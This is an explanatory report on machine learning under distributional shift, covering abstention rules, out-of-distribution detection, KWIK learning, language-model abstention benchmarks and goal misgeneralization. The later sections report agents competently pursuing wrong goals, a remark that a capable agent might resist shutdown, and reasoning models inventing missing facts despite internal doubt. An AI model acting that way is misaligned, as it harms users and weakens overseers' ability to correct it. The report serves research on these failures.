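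He also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A reader pointed out that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some environment could produce the bad outcome regardless of the agent's actions. Either the judge must assess the agent's decisions, or the model must limit what the environment can do. *Online Learning 2* sets out conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, but describes them as very tricky to meet. Its method also depends on knowing the distribution of inputs, which may be unknown after a distributional shift.

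### The objection from decision theory

A decision theorist could object that this required no new idea. The loss function in the definition of risk can take any values, so a wrong turn can have a loss of 1 and driving onto the tracks a loss of 1,000. Minimizing expected loss then gives the crossings their proper weight.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for abstaining. (This is C. K. Chow, not the Chow whose theorem on planning Dietterich cites.) Suppose that an error costs Cₑ, asking costs Cᵣ and a correct answer costs nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of Cₑ times the probability of error, so a system should ask whenever

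P(error | x) > Cᵣ / Cₑ

The speech recognizer's 80% threshold came from this rule, with penalties of 10 for an error and 2 for asking. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that such a system does not need the exact probability. Whether the correct confidence is 88% or 96%, the decision is the same because both are above the threshold.

Chow's paper also shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose developers raise the permitted probability of error from 19% to 21%, and the system answers another 5% of all cases. About a fifth of these answers will be wrong, which adds 1 percentage point to the error rate. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate without any labels, provided the probabilities are right. Chow published this forty years before Donmez and colleagues named the problem of unsupervised risk estimation.

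When some errors are worse than others, the system should ask for help if the loss from asking is smaller than the expected loss from acting alone. This is a form of the rule that *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states for losses in general. Suppose that asking a remote operator counts as a loss of 1 for the delivery robot. If the robot cannot tell crossings from ordinary junctions, acting alone has an expected loss of 1.05, so it should ask at every junction. If it can recognize crossings, it needs to ask only there, and its average loss falls to about 0.05.

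Cost-sensitive learning applies the same reasoning to different kinds of error. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as referring a healthy patient to a specialist, a model should recommend referral whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. The planning method that Dietterich recommends is a form of risk-sensitive learning, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. *Concrete Problems* reviews risk-sensitive methods but cites no work on cost-sensitive learning.

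### When the probability is wrong

A defender of the safety agendas can reply that Chow's rule relies on an estimated probability of error, which distributional shift can make wrong, as it did for the speech recognizer on the street. Suppose asking costs 1 and an error costs 1,000, so the system should ask whenever the probability of error exceeds 0.1%. After a shift, it reports 99.95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. It calculates an expected cost of 0.5 for acting, half the cost of asking, so it acts, even though the true expected cost is 200.

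Researchers who worked on abstention already knew of this weakness. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, but developers need labelled cases to set these thresholds well and may have none after a shift. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which is rare in practice. Older research also considered abstaining when an input is unlike the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from rejecting ambiguous cases and cites work on it from 1985.

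A wrong probability can also make a system too cautious. At the specialist clinic described earlier, 10% of patients without a shadow on their scan have cancer, so the 2% threshold means doctors should refer everyone. At the general practice, only 10 of the 8,920 patients without a shadow (about 0.1%) have cancer, so doctors should refer only patients with a shadow. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed cancer 50, this policy costs 1,490. If the practice used the clinic's probabilities, it would refer all 10,000 patients, at a cost of 9,900.

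The decision theorist's second answer is that the system's probability of error should include the chance of a shift. In the example with a cost of 1,000, suppose the system is right 99.95% of the time if conditions are unchanged and 80% of the time if they have changed. Its overall probability of error passes 0.1% once the chance of a change exceeds about 1 in 400. The system should then ask, and Chow's rule again gives the right result. This answers the reply in principle, but somebody has to estimate the chance of a change. The system will ask if the estimate is 1 in 200 and act if it is 1 in 1,000, and developers may have no evidence that favors either. Varshney mentions that some decision theorists would express all uncertainty as probability, but he keeps risk and uncertainty apart.

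High stakes make this problem much worse. With the speech recognizer's penalties of 10 and 2, an overconfident system that is right only 80% of the time loses nothing by answering instead of asking, because both have an expected penalty of 2. If the penalty for an error were 1,000, the same overconfidence would lead it to give answers with an expected penalty of 200. High stakes also make the probabilities harder to check. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 20%, developers need 14 correct answers in a row on labelled cases from p*. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need 2,995.

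Despite the reply, Chow's rule remains correct for a system with correct probabilities. But the reply shows that penalizing errors is not enough, because a high penalty requires more precise probabilities than developers can usually verify after a shift. In practice, the rule also works only if someone can respond in time. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that when decisions take milliseconds, the only workable form of abstention is to stop safely, as a train does when its driver releases a dead man's switch.

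### Low stakes and high stakes

Dietterich sorts applications by how easily people can manage the errors. He calls personal assistants, advertising and recommendation engines low-stakes, and self-driving cars, surgery, power grids, stock trading and weapons high-stakes. In a 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment, Christiano instead defines a setting as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

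Suppose that a recommender makes 1,000 decisions a day, that each error causes a loss of 1, and that a shift raises its error rate from 5% to 20%. If the developers need ten days to collect labels and retrain it, the shift adds losses of 1,500, or about 8% of the losses in a normal year. The mistakes provide the labels from p* that Amodei and colleagues assume to be scarce. For the delivery robot, one mistake at a crossing may do irreparable damage before anyone can retrain it. Christiano's condition also depends on how quickly errors are discovered. A model that predicts lung cancer five years ahead can repeat a mistake for five years before anyone discovers it, so its setting may not be low-stakes even if each error does little harm.

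Slow harm is also hard to fit into the model of catastrophes. *Low vs High Stakes Alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's ideas, leaves out bad results that build up through many small steps and warns that a judge cannot label every bad outcome a catastrophe.

Some recent work on language models returns to Chow's approach. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and others argue that many tests encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is right more than nine times in ten.

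This scoring works less well when the stakes are very high. At a threshold of 99.9%, the penalty is 999 points, so one wrong answer cancels 999 right ones. The score on a test of 1,000 questions then depends heavily on luck. Such a test also measures abstention only on questions from its own distribution.

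## Knowing when inputs are out of distribution

Before a system can abstain on the right inputs, its designers have to decide what it should detect. The 2016 agendas differed on this. Varshney wanted to send inputs with rare combinations of features to a human. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system to detect when its training data don't determine the answer. Amodei and colleagues wanted it to detect when it is performing badly. Engineers often use a fourth signal, the model's own uncertainty, as a substitute for the other three.

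### Four conditions that can occur separately

A system can predict correctly on an input unlike any it has seen. Suppose the energy a delivery robot uses on a road is the sum of fixed but unknown amounts for cobbles, a slope and a bend. It has used 3 units on roads with all three features and 1 unit on a road with only cobbles. A road with a slope and a bend but no cobbles is new to the robot, but it must use 2 units there, the difference between the two amounts. The numbers come from an example in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), in which an agent learns the costs of paths through a network.

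A model can also be uncertain about an ordinary input. A program that has recorded a million tosses of a fair coin gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. That toss is like all the others, and the data are enough to estimate the probability almost exactly, but the program will still guess wrong half the time.

A model can be confident about a common input even when its training data don't determine the answer. Suppose a courier's parcels weigh anything from 0 to 11 kilograms with equal probability, and a program has to learn the weight above which customers pay a surcharge. Its training examples are four parcels of 1 to 4 kilograms without a surcharge and four of 7 to 10 kilograms with one. Any limit between 4 and 7 kilograms fits these examples. If the program uses 4.5 with full confidence, it will add a surcharge to a 5-kilogram parcel, perhaps wrongly. Its error rate is the same in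 use as on held-out parcels, because the distribution of parcels hasn't changed.

Finally, the error rate can rise with no other sign of trouble. The spam filter described earlier went from a 2% error rate to about 30% for a user who wanted to keep the newsletters, even though the mail was ordinary, the filter was as confident as before, and its training data were plentiful and consistent.

Engineers may also need to know what caused a gap in a system's knowledge. Hodge and colleagues give three ways in which a self-driving car built for Europe might misread a traffic sign. The sign might be Chinese, outside the conditions the designers vouch for. It might be a European sign that appears in very few training images. Or it might be a European sign that appears often enough, but the training settings the developers chose kept the model from learning it. More European images would help only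 with the rare sign.

### Detectors from before 2016

A trained neural network returns an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. In a 1994 paper on novelty detection, Christopher Bishop proposed estimating how densely the training inputs cover each region of the input space and distrusting the network where the density is low. He tried this on a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines.

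Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an accurate density is not always the best detector. In their example, the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new inputs follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. Given one input of each kind, a detector that flags the one with the lower training density picks out the new input 86% of the time, while a detector that flags the larger number does so 92% of the time. But the second detector would be right only 8% of the time if the new inputs had a mean of −2, and the training data don't show which way the inputs will shift.

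Open-set recognition deals with kinds of input that were absent from training, such as the twigs that Dietterich's program had to label as insects. Walter Scheirer and others formally defined the problem in 2013. They observed that a linear classifier for cats and dogs labels half of all possible inputs "cat", however far those inputs are from any cat in its training data. They added a penalty for assigning a label to regions far from the training examples, and built a classifier with a second boundary parallel to the first. It labels an input "cat" only if it falls between the two planes, though the region between them is still infinite in the other directions.

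A third line of research, selective classification, studies the trade-off between how often a classifier answers and how often its answers are wrong. Chow's rule gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are known. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener considered a classifier that answers only when all the candidate rules that fit the training data agree. If the correct rule is among the candidates and the labels contain no noise, this classifier never errs, whatever distribution the inputs come from. But a classifier that answers 90% of the time on the training distribution may almost never answer after a shift.

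### Why conformal prediction needs exchangeable data

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others set out in a 2005 book, replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. Suppose a medical program gives a probability to each of several diagnoses. Its developers take 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. They score each patient by 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the program did badly. They find the 95th lowest score. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than that.

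If the 99 patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable, the list has a 95% probability of containing the correct diagnosis, even if the program's own probabilities are poor. This is because the new patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the patients are ranked by the scores of their correct diagnoses, and the list omits the correct diagnosis only if the new patient takes one of the last five.

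Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, although each card depends on the ones already dealt. Taylor and colleagues object that exchangeability is only slightly weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws.

The proof fails under distributional shift because the new patient no longer has an equal chance of every place. Suppose the program moves to a hospital where 80% of patients have a disease it handles badly, and 60% of these patients score above the cut-off. If the other 20% are like the original patients, the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95%, or 51%, of patients. Nothing signals the failure, because a list with one wrong diagnosis looks just like a list with one right diagnosis. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and others repaired the guarantee for covariate shift by giving the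 known patients importance weights, but developers must know the weights to use this method.

Taylor and colleagues see some value in conformal prediction for detecting ambiguity, since a program has to list several answers for ambiguous cases if its lists are to include the right one 95% of the time. But the 95% is an average over all patients. The lists could include the right diagnosis for everyone with a common disease and miss it for everyone with a rare one, as long as the rare disease accounts for no more than 5% of cases.

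### KWIK learning on the tank pictures

KWIK learning makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. In Li, Littman and Walsh's definition, an adversary chooses the rule to be learned from a known set and then chooses every input. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within a set margin of the truth or reply "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. The run fails if any answer falls outside that margin. The learner must keep the probability of failure low and the number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed limit. Because the adversary can choose any inputs, the guarantee also covers inputs that change in response to what the learner does.

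Suppose that in the tank pictures used for training, every Soviet tank stood on dry ground in sunshine and was photographed on the first roll of film, while every American tank stood on wet ground under clouds and was photographed on the second. Four rules fit these pictures, one based on the tank's shape, one on the light, one on the film and one on the ground. The learner keeps all four and then receives five new pictures.

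| New picture | Predictions of the remaining rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny, first roll, dry | All four: Soviet | It answers "Soviet", correctly |
| American tank, sunny, second roll, wet | Light: Soviet. Shape, film and ground: American | It asks, and drops the light rule |
| American tank, sunny, first roll, wet | Film: Soviet. Shape and ground: American | It asks, and drops the film rule |
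| Soviet tank, cloudy, second roll, dry | Shape and ground: Soviet | It answers "Soviet", correctly |
| Soviet tank, cloudy, second roll, wet | Shape: Soviet. Ground: American | It asks, and drops the ground rule |

After three questions only the shape rule is left, so the learner never needs to ask again. As mentioned earlier, a learner with k rules, one of them right, asks at most k − 1 times and makes no errors. The fourth picture was unusual because no Soviet tank in the training set stood under clouds, but by then the remaining rules agreed about it.

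If the shape rule is removed from the set and the learner sees the same pictures, it again answers the first correctly, drops the light rule after the second and drops the film rule after the third. This leaves only the ground rule. The learner gets the fourth picture right by luck, then calls the Soviet tank on wet ground American without asking. If the ground has nothing to do with the army when the system is in use, half of its answers will be wrong from then on, and it will give them all without asking.

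Li, Littman and Walsh note that a learner can discover that the right rule is missing when no rules remain. That cannot happen here, because the learner asks only when some rules predict "Soviet" and others predict "American", so at least one rule remains whatever the human replies.

Refusing to guess can also require many more questions. Suppose the right rule is that certain features out of 40 must all be present. A learner that is allowed to guess can find the rule with at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million questions. Noisy labels increase the number further. If people label the same picture differently, a KWIK learner that must estimate the share of "Soviet" labels to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, may have to ask 738 times by Li, Littman and Walsh's formula.

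Taylor and colleagues note that KWIK works only if the right rule is in its set of candidate rules, is efficient only when that set is simple, and may need exponentially many labels in the variant that allows the right rule to be missing. They write that a learner would ideally notice patterns that none of its rules capture and flag its predictions as doubtful. They add that KWIK represents ambiguity as disagreement among specific rules, and that another representation may work better.

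In her 2016 talk, Taylor explained the problem of the missing rule more simply. She said the real universe will not be in the set because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". Her approach gave each rule a starting probability and assumed only that these probabilities contain a grain of truth, meaning that if the true probability of a rule is P, the system's own must be at least P/k for some fixed number k. A Bayesian predictor that meets this condition has a total log loss at most ln k higher than one that starts with the true probabilities, however many predictions it makes. For k = 100, this limit is about 4.6. The bound limits the number of harmful surprises, but a single surprise can still be a catastrophe. Taylor reported only that initial results looked promising in some cases.

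### Joining detection to a response

Bishop's and Scheirer's methods end with a warning or a rejected input. Amodei and colleagues wanted the system to then respond, for example by asking questions, gathering information or following a cautious policy, as described earlier. They knew of no work that combined cautious policies with methods for detecting out-of-distribution failures, and they called the proper response to such failures a "mostly unexplored" challenge for reinforcement learning.

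Some agents could tell known situations from unknown ones before 2016. R-max, an algorithm from 2002, counts how often an agent has tried each action in each situation and treats rarely tried ones as if they led to the highest possible reward, so the agent tries them. KWIK learning grew out of this research. Suppose the delivery robot's usual route has four roads with all three features and one with only cobbles, and costs 13 units. Another route has four roads with all three features and two with only a bend. An ordinary learner might guess that each feature costs 1 unit, which fits everything the robot has seen. It would then expect the second route to cost 14 and never try it. A KWIK learner recognizes that its data do not determine the cost of a bend. It tries the route, finds that bends cost nothing, and saves a unit on every later trip. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and colleagues,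 2011), the longer journal version, demonstrated such uses in reinforcement learning.

But these agents explore unfamiliar situations instead of treating them with caution. A robot that explored a level crossing this way would drive onto the tracks to learn what happens there. Amodei and colleagues make the same criticism of R-max in their section on safe exploration.

Research on planning under uncertainty had come closer to the kind of response the 2016 agendas called for. In a well-known problem from a 1998 paper by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra, an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other earns 10. Listening takes away 1 point and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right door has an expected value of −6.5 points, so the agent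 listens again. After a second growl from the left, there is a 97% chance that the tiger is there, and the expected value of opening the right door rises to 6.7 points.

This is the same behavior as moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room, but the agent has to know how reliable its hearing is. If noise had cut that reliability to 60% without the agent knowing, two growls would give a probability of only 69%, and opening the door would have an expected value of −23.8 points. The method handles what Dietterich calls known unknowns, but distributional shift is an unknown unknown.

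In 2009, Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso presented a program that learned tasks such as simulated driving from a person's demonstrations. It asked for another demonstration when its confidence was low or, as a separate test, when the situation was too far from any it had seen. However, the program learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

So the agenda's claim is too broad if it covers all agents that respond to their own ignorance. It holds up better for an agent that learns from rewards with a deep network, detects that its perception has become unreliable and then acts cautiously. In 2017 Charles Richter and Nicholas Roy worked on a related problem, building a robot that navigated with a neural network and switched to more cautious driving when its camera images looked unfamiliar. Planning how to respond to alarms is now an ordinary part of safety engineering. Hodge and colleagues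 describe a deployment stage in which developers specify the immediate action for each alarm, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause.

### The 2016 baseline and its critics

In October 2016, four months after *Concrete Problems*, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested a simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest of these probabilities as a measure of how familiar an input was. They knew this number was a poor measure of the chance that the classifier was right, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits usually got higher confidence than noise, so a threshold could still separate many of them from it.

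They measured success by how often a randomly chosen familiar input got higher confidence than a randomly chosen foreign one. Guessing would score 50%. A classifier trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles scored about 95% against pictures of scenes, and the digit classifier scored about 85% against printed letters. They ran similar tests on text and on speech with background noise. Many later methods did better on standard tests, but Li, Lu and colleagues report that simple detectors like this one still tend to match the best.

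A detector can get such scores and still perform poorly. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, detectors based on the classifiers' uncertainty let through over 60% of the foreign pictures on average. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are foreign. A detector with these rates would raise 495 false alarms and catch fewer than 40 foreign pictures, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

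Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better versions of these methods cannot solve the problem, because the methods don't measure whether an input is out of distribution. One group measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so classifiers have good reason to be uncertain about them, and uncertainty separates them poorly from out-of-distribution pictures. Another group measures how far an input is from the training data, using the features the network has learned. A network trained on planes, cats and trucks never had to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When the researchers showed it dogs, a distance-based detector scored 54%, barely better than guessing.

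They also tested several proposed remedies:

- More training data made a Bayesian classifier worse at detection, because it became certain of its parameters and behaved more like an ordinary classifier. In the same way, the KWIK learner stopped asking once it had only the ground rule left.
- An extra "anything else" class worked only for inputs like the foreign examples used in training. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an extra class of cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice.
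- Training a network to be uncertain about a large set of foreign pictures improved detection on most tests, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%.

The last result affects *Concrete Problems*, which says a model should both perform well on new data and detect when it performs badly. Training for one of these goals can make the model worse at the other. For example, a speech recognizer performs well on a noisy street if its internal features ignore the noise, but those features then carry less information about whether noise is present.

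The critique is less damaging to the agenda than its title suggests. Li, Lu and colleagues ask whether an input comes from a different distribution, while Amodei and colleagues cared about bad performance. A speech recognizer doesn't have to raise an alarm about an unfamiliar accent if it transcribes the speech correctly. In one of the critique's tests, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another left over 95% of the examples from a second dataset unflagged. But that dataset poses the same task, so the model may have judged many of them correctly. When a classifier is given a picture of an entirely new kind of object, it has no correct label to choose, so any confident answer is wrong and gives no warning of the error.

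### When detection is impossible

Detecting unusual inputs has theoretical limits, as does performing well after a shift. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved several theorems on when no algorithm can learn to detect such inputs, but they note that some of the conditions may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that learning to tell familiar inputs from foreign ones can be impossible even when the two never coincide. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and no training input lies between 0.50 and 0.51. Foreign inputs may fill that gap, or familiar ones may just not have turned up there yet. Any finite sample leaves such gaps, and without a further assumption the learner has no basis for deciding which kind of input belongs in them.

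Detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from foreign ones. The detector then accepts an input only if it lies within that distance of some training example. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. They prove similar results for distributions whose density changes smoothly.

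The number of examples can still be enormous. Suppose inputs have 10 features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the detector accepts an input if some training example is within 0.1 of it on every feature. Each example then covers at most 0.2¹⁰ of the space, or about one ten-millionth, so accepting 95% of familiar inputs takes more than nine million examples. Images have thousands of features rather than 10. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data and the standard tests have convenient properties, but they do not identify those properties.

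### Whether language models abstain when they should

A language model can confidently give a wrong answer even when no distribution has shifted. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They expect this because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of the share never seen, a result the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. A question about an unseen birthday looks like one about any other birthday, so a detector of unusual inputs would not help.

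The theory behind this result also conflates unusual statements with wrong ones. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement in the distribution of documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues define errors separately and show that their bound applies under both definitions.

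Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists because tests reward guessing. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows 60 of the answers scores 60 if it abstains on the rest and 70 on average if it guesses. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models abstain when they should. The researchers gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including over 35,000 with no definite answer. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have answers that changed after the model's training. The researchers made some mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting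 the information needed to solve them. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Abstention ranged from almost perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to almost none on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Letting one of these models reason longer before answering raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset.

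The questions with outdated answers come closest to distributional shift, because the correct answers to the same questions have changed since training. On one such dataset, models that were more accurate on the other questions tended to abstain less. A developer who chose the more accurate model would therefore have got one that was worse at recognizing when its knowledge was outdated.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training with rewards for correct answers makes models too definite. This fits Kalai's explanation, and models abstained less often after a training stage of that kind. But the comparison covers the whole stage, so it does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

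Some of these models were worse at abstaining than at detecting when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain, and it proposes a method to improve this. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an instruction describing when to abstain helped without causing many more unnecessary refusals, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

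## When skills carry over to new situations but goals do not

A system that neither abstains nor asks for help after a distributional shift will keep acting. The harm it does depends on what it can still do and what goal it pursues. Capability robustness means the system stays competent under the shift, and goal robustness means it continues to pursue the intended goal; a system can have either without the other.

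In training, the delivery robot's company rewards it whenever a parcel reaches the person named on the label. People in the training town turn on their porch lights whenever they expect a parcel and at no other time, so a robot that looks for a lit porch earns the same reward as one that looks for the right address. The company then moves the robot to a town with heavy snow, where many households leave their porch lights on all night.

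| | The goal carries over | The goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Skills carry over** | The robot gets through the snow and delivers to the right person | The robot gets through the snow and gives the parcel to a stranger with a lit porch |
| **Skills do not carry over** | The robot sets off for the right house and gets stuck | The robot sets off for a lit porch and gets stuck |

An observer could not easily tell the two stuck robots apart. The wrong goal matters once a robot is competent enough to pursue it. Suppose the parcels contain medicine, and a correct delivery earns 1 point, a parcel still on the robot earns 0, and a delivery to a stranger loses 10. If the lit porch is the right one for 80% of parcels, each delivery there loses 1.2 points on average (0.8 − 2). A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day loses 60 points, and a better one that makes 100 loses 120. Better driving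 improves the score only if the lit porch is right for more than 10 in 11 parcels.

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) also concluded that people would rather have some systems become totally confused in a new situation than competently pursue the wrong objective. A sufficiently capable agent might resist attempts to shut it down. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) add that a capable agent with the wrong objective can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent one causes only accidents. But accidents can also be terrible, and they don't require a wrong goal, as with the robot that drove onto the railway tracks.

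*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways, losing its skills in one test and keeping them but pursuing the wrong goal in another. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changed between episodes. During training, a bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which would usually earn a score of about 0 or 1. When they swapped the bot for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following the bot even though it could observe each penalty.

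### How researchers arrived at the distinction

Langosco and colleagues trace informal discussion of related worries to two 2016 posts, each by a co-author of one of that year's two main agendas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda, posted in March, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, posted in November.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the problem its first long treatment three years later, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible settings of a network. If the network it finds also runs a search, there are two objectives. Programmers write the first, and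 the second is whatever happened to produce good results in training. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word meaning "below", and uses "inner alignment" for the task of making the two objectives match.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might reliably go to the door, or it might just as reliably go to the red objects. The paper describes the second case as one where the agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not. It also compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on genes but produced people who may decide to have no children, though it offers this only as an analogy. The paper reports no experiments,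 and it expresses the view that no machine learning system of the time produced dangerous mesa-optimizers.

Mikulik, one of the five authors, published his note two months later. It replaces the usual single scale of robustness, which describes how well a system keeps working, with one scale for capabilities and another for alignment. He conceded that the single scale has a practical advantage, because anyone can measure how far a score falls after a shift, while there was no obvious way to measure either of the other two.

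Evan Hubinger's November 2020 post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, made the split independent of whether a network runs an internal search. It defines a system's behavioral objective as the objective an ideal observer would infer from its actions. A system is capability robust if it does well on that objective outside its training distribution. It is objective robust, or goal robust in this report's terms, if doing perfectly on that objective would also serve the objective it was trained on. Hubinger concludes that if the training objective captures what people want and the system is goal robust, its behavioral objective is good, and that if the system is also capability robust, it will take no action that people would judge dangerous.

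Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments on the problem, which they initially called "objective robustness failure". They renamed it "goal misgeneralization" at the suggestion of Rohin Shah, whose own group published a more general definition in 2022. Under that definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation is capable of the intended task, but its behavior fits another goal instead of the intended one. A system counts as capable if a small amount of further training or prompting would get it to do the task well. Shah and colleagues treat a goal as a description that fits what the system does in a given setting, so they don't require the system to carry out an internal search or contain a representation of a goal.

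### Why the agendas had no place for it

Amodei and colleagues attributed failures under distributional shift to faulty beliefs, not to a wrong objective. This assumes that a system trained on an objective ends up pursuing it. If an agent trained to reach a door has instead learned to reach red things, it will go to a red object even when told exactly where the blue door is. This failure doesn't fit their wrong-objective category either, because the reward was correct throughout.

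The formal statement of the problem in *Concrete Problems* is wider than the paper's classification, though. It covers any failure to perform well on the new distribution, whatever the cause, so Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as a subproblem of the robustness the paper describes. The agenda's second aim, that a system should recognize when it is doing badly, is lost, because the agent in the maze is doing very well by the standard of reaching red things.

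The Institute's inductive ambiguity came closer, because Taylor and colleagues started from data that fit several rules. A small example from Shah and colleagues shows how this produces a wrong goal. Alice's software assistant learns to book flights from her past choices. It scores a flight by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight, and it looks for weights that explain what she chose. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight. On one occasion she had three options:

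- a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7, which scores −10
- a night flight with one stop at a cost of 4, which scores −12
- a day flight with one stop at a cost of 8, which scores −13

Alice took the first flight. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 give these flights scores of 9, 1 and 3, and so predict the same choice. They also predict her other choice in the data. An assistant that settles on these weights acts as if Alice likes expensive flights and flying at night. If it later chooses between two non-stop flights, a day flight costing 4 and a night flight costing 9, it books the night flight.

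An assistant that kept both sets of weights would notice that they give different answers about the new flights, and would ask Alice. Taylor and colleagues wanted this behavior, and Shah and colleagues propose it as one remedy. Shah and colleagues cite the KWIK framework, which the Institute's agenda had also drawn on, and acknowledge that such a system may be too cautious.

### The lava and the coin

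Two sets of experiments with simple games show what each kind of failure looks like in trained agents.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of small test environments, including one for distributional shift. In it, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on only one layout. In the test, the bridge has moved one cell up or down.

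The researchers trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. They did this 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. An agent that crossed in 10 steps would score about 40. In the test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others walked into the same wall until the episode ended.

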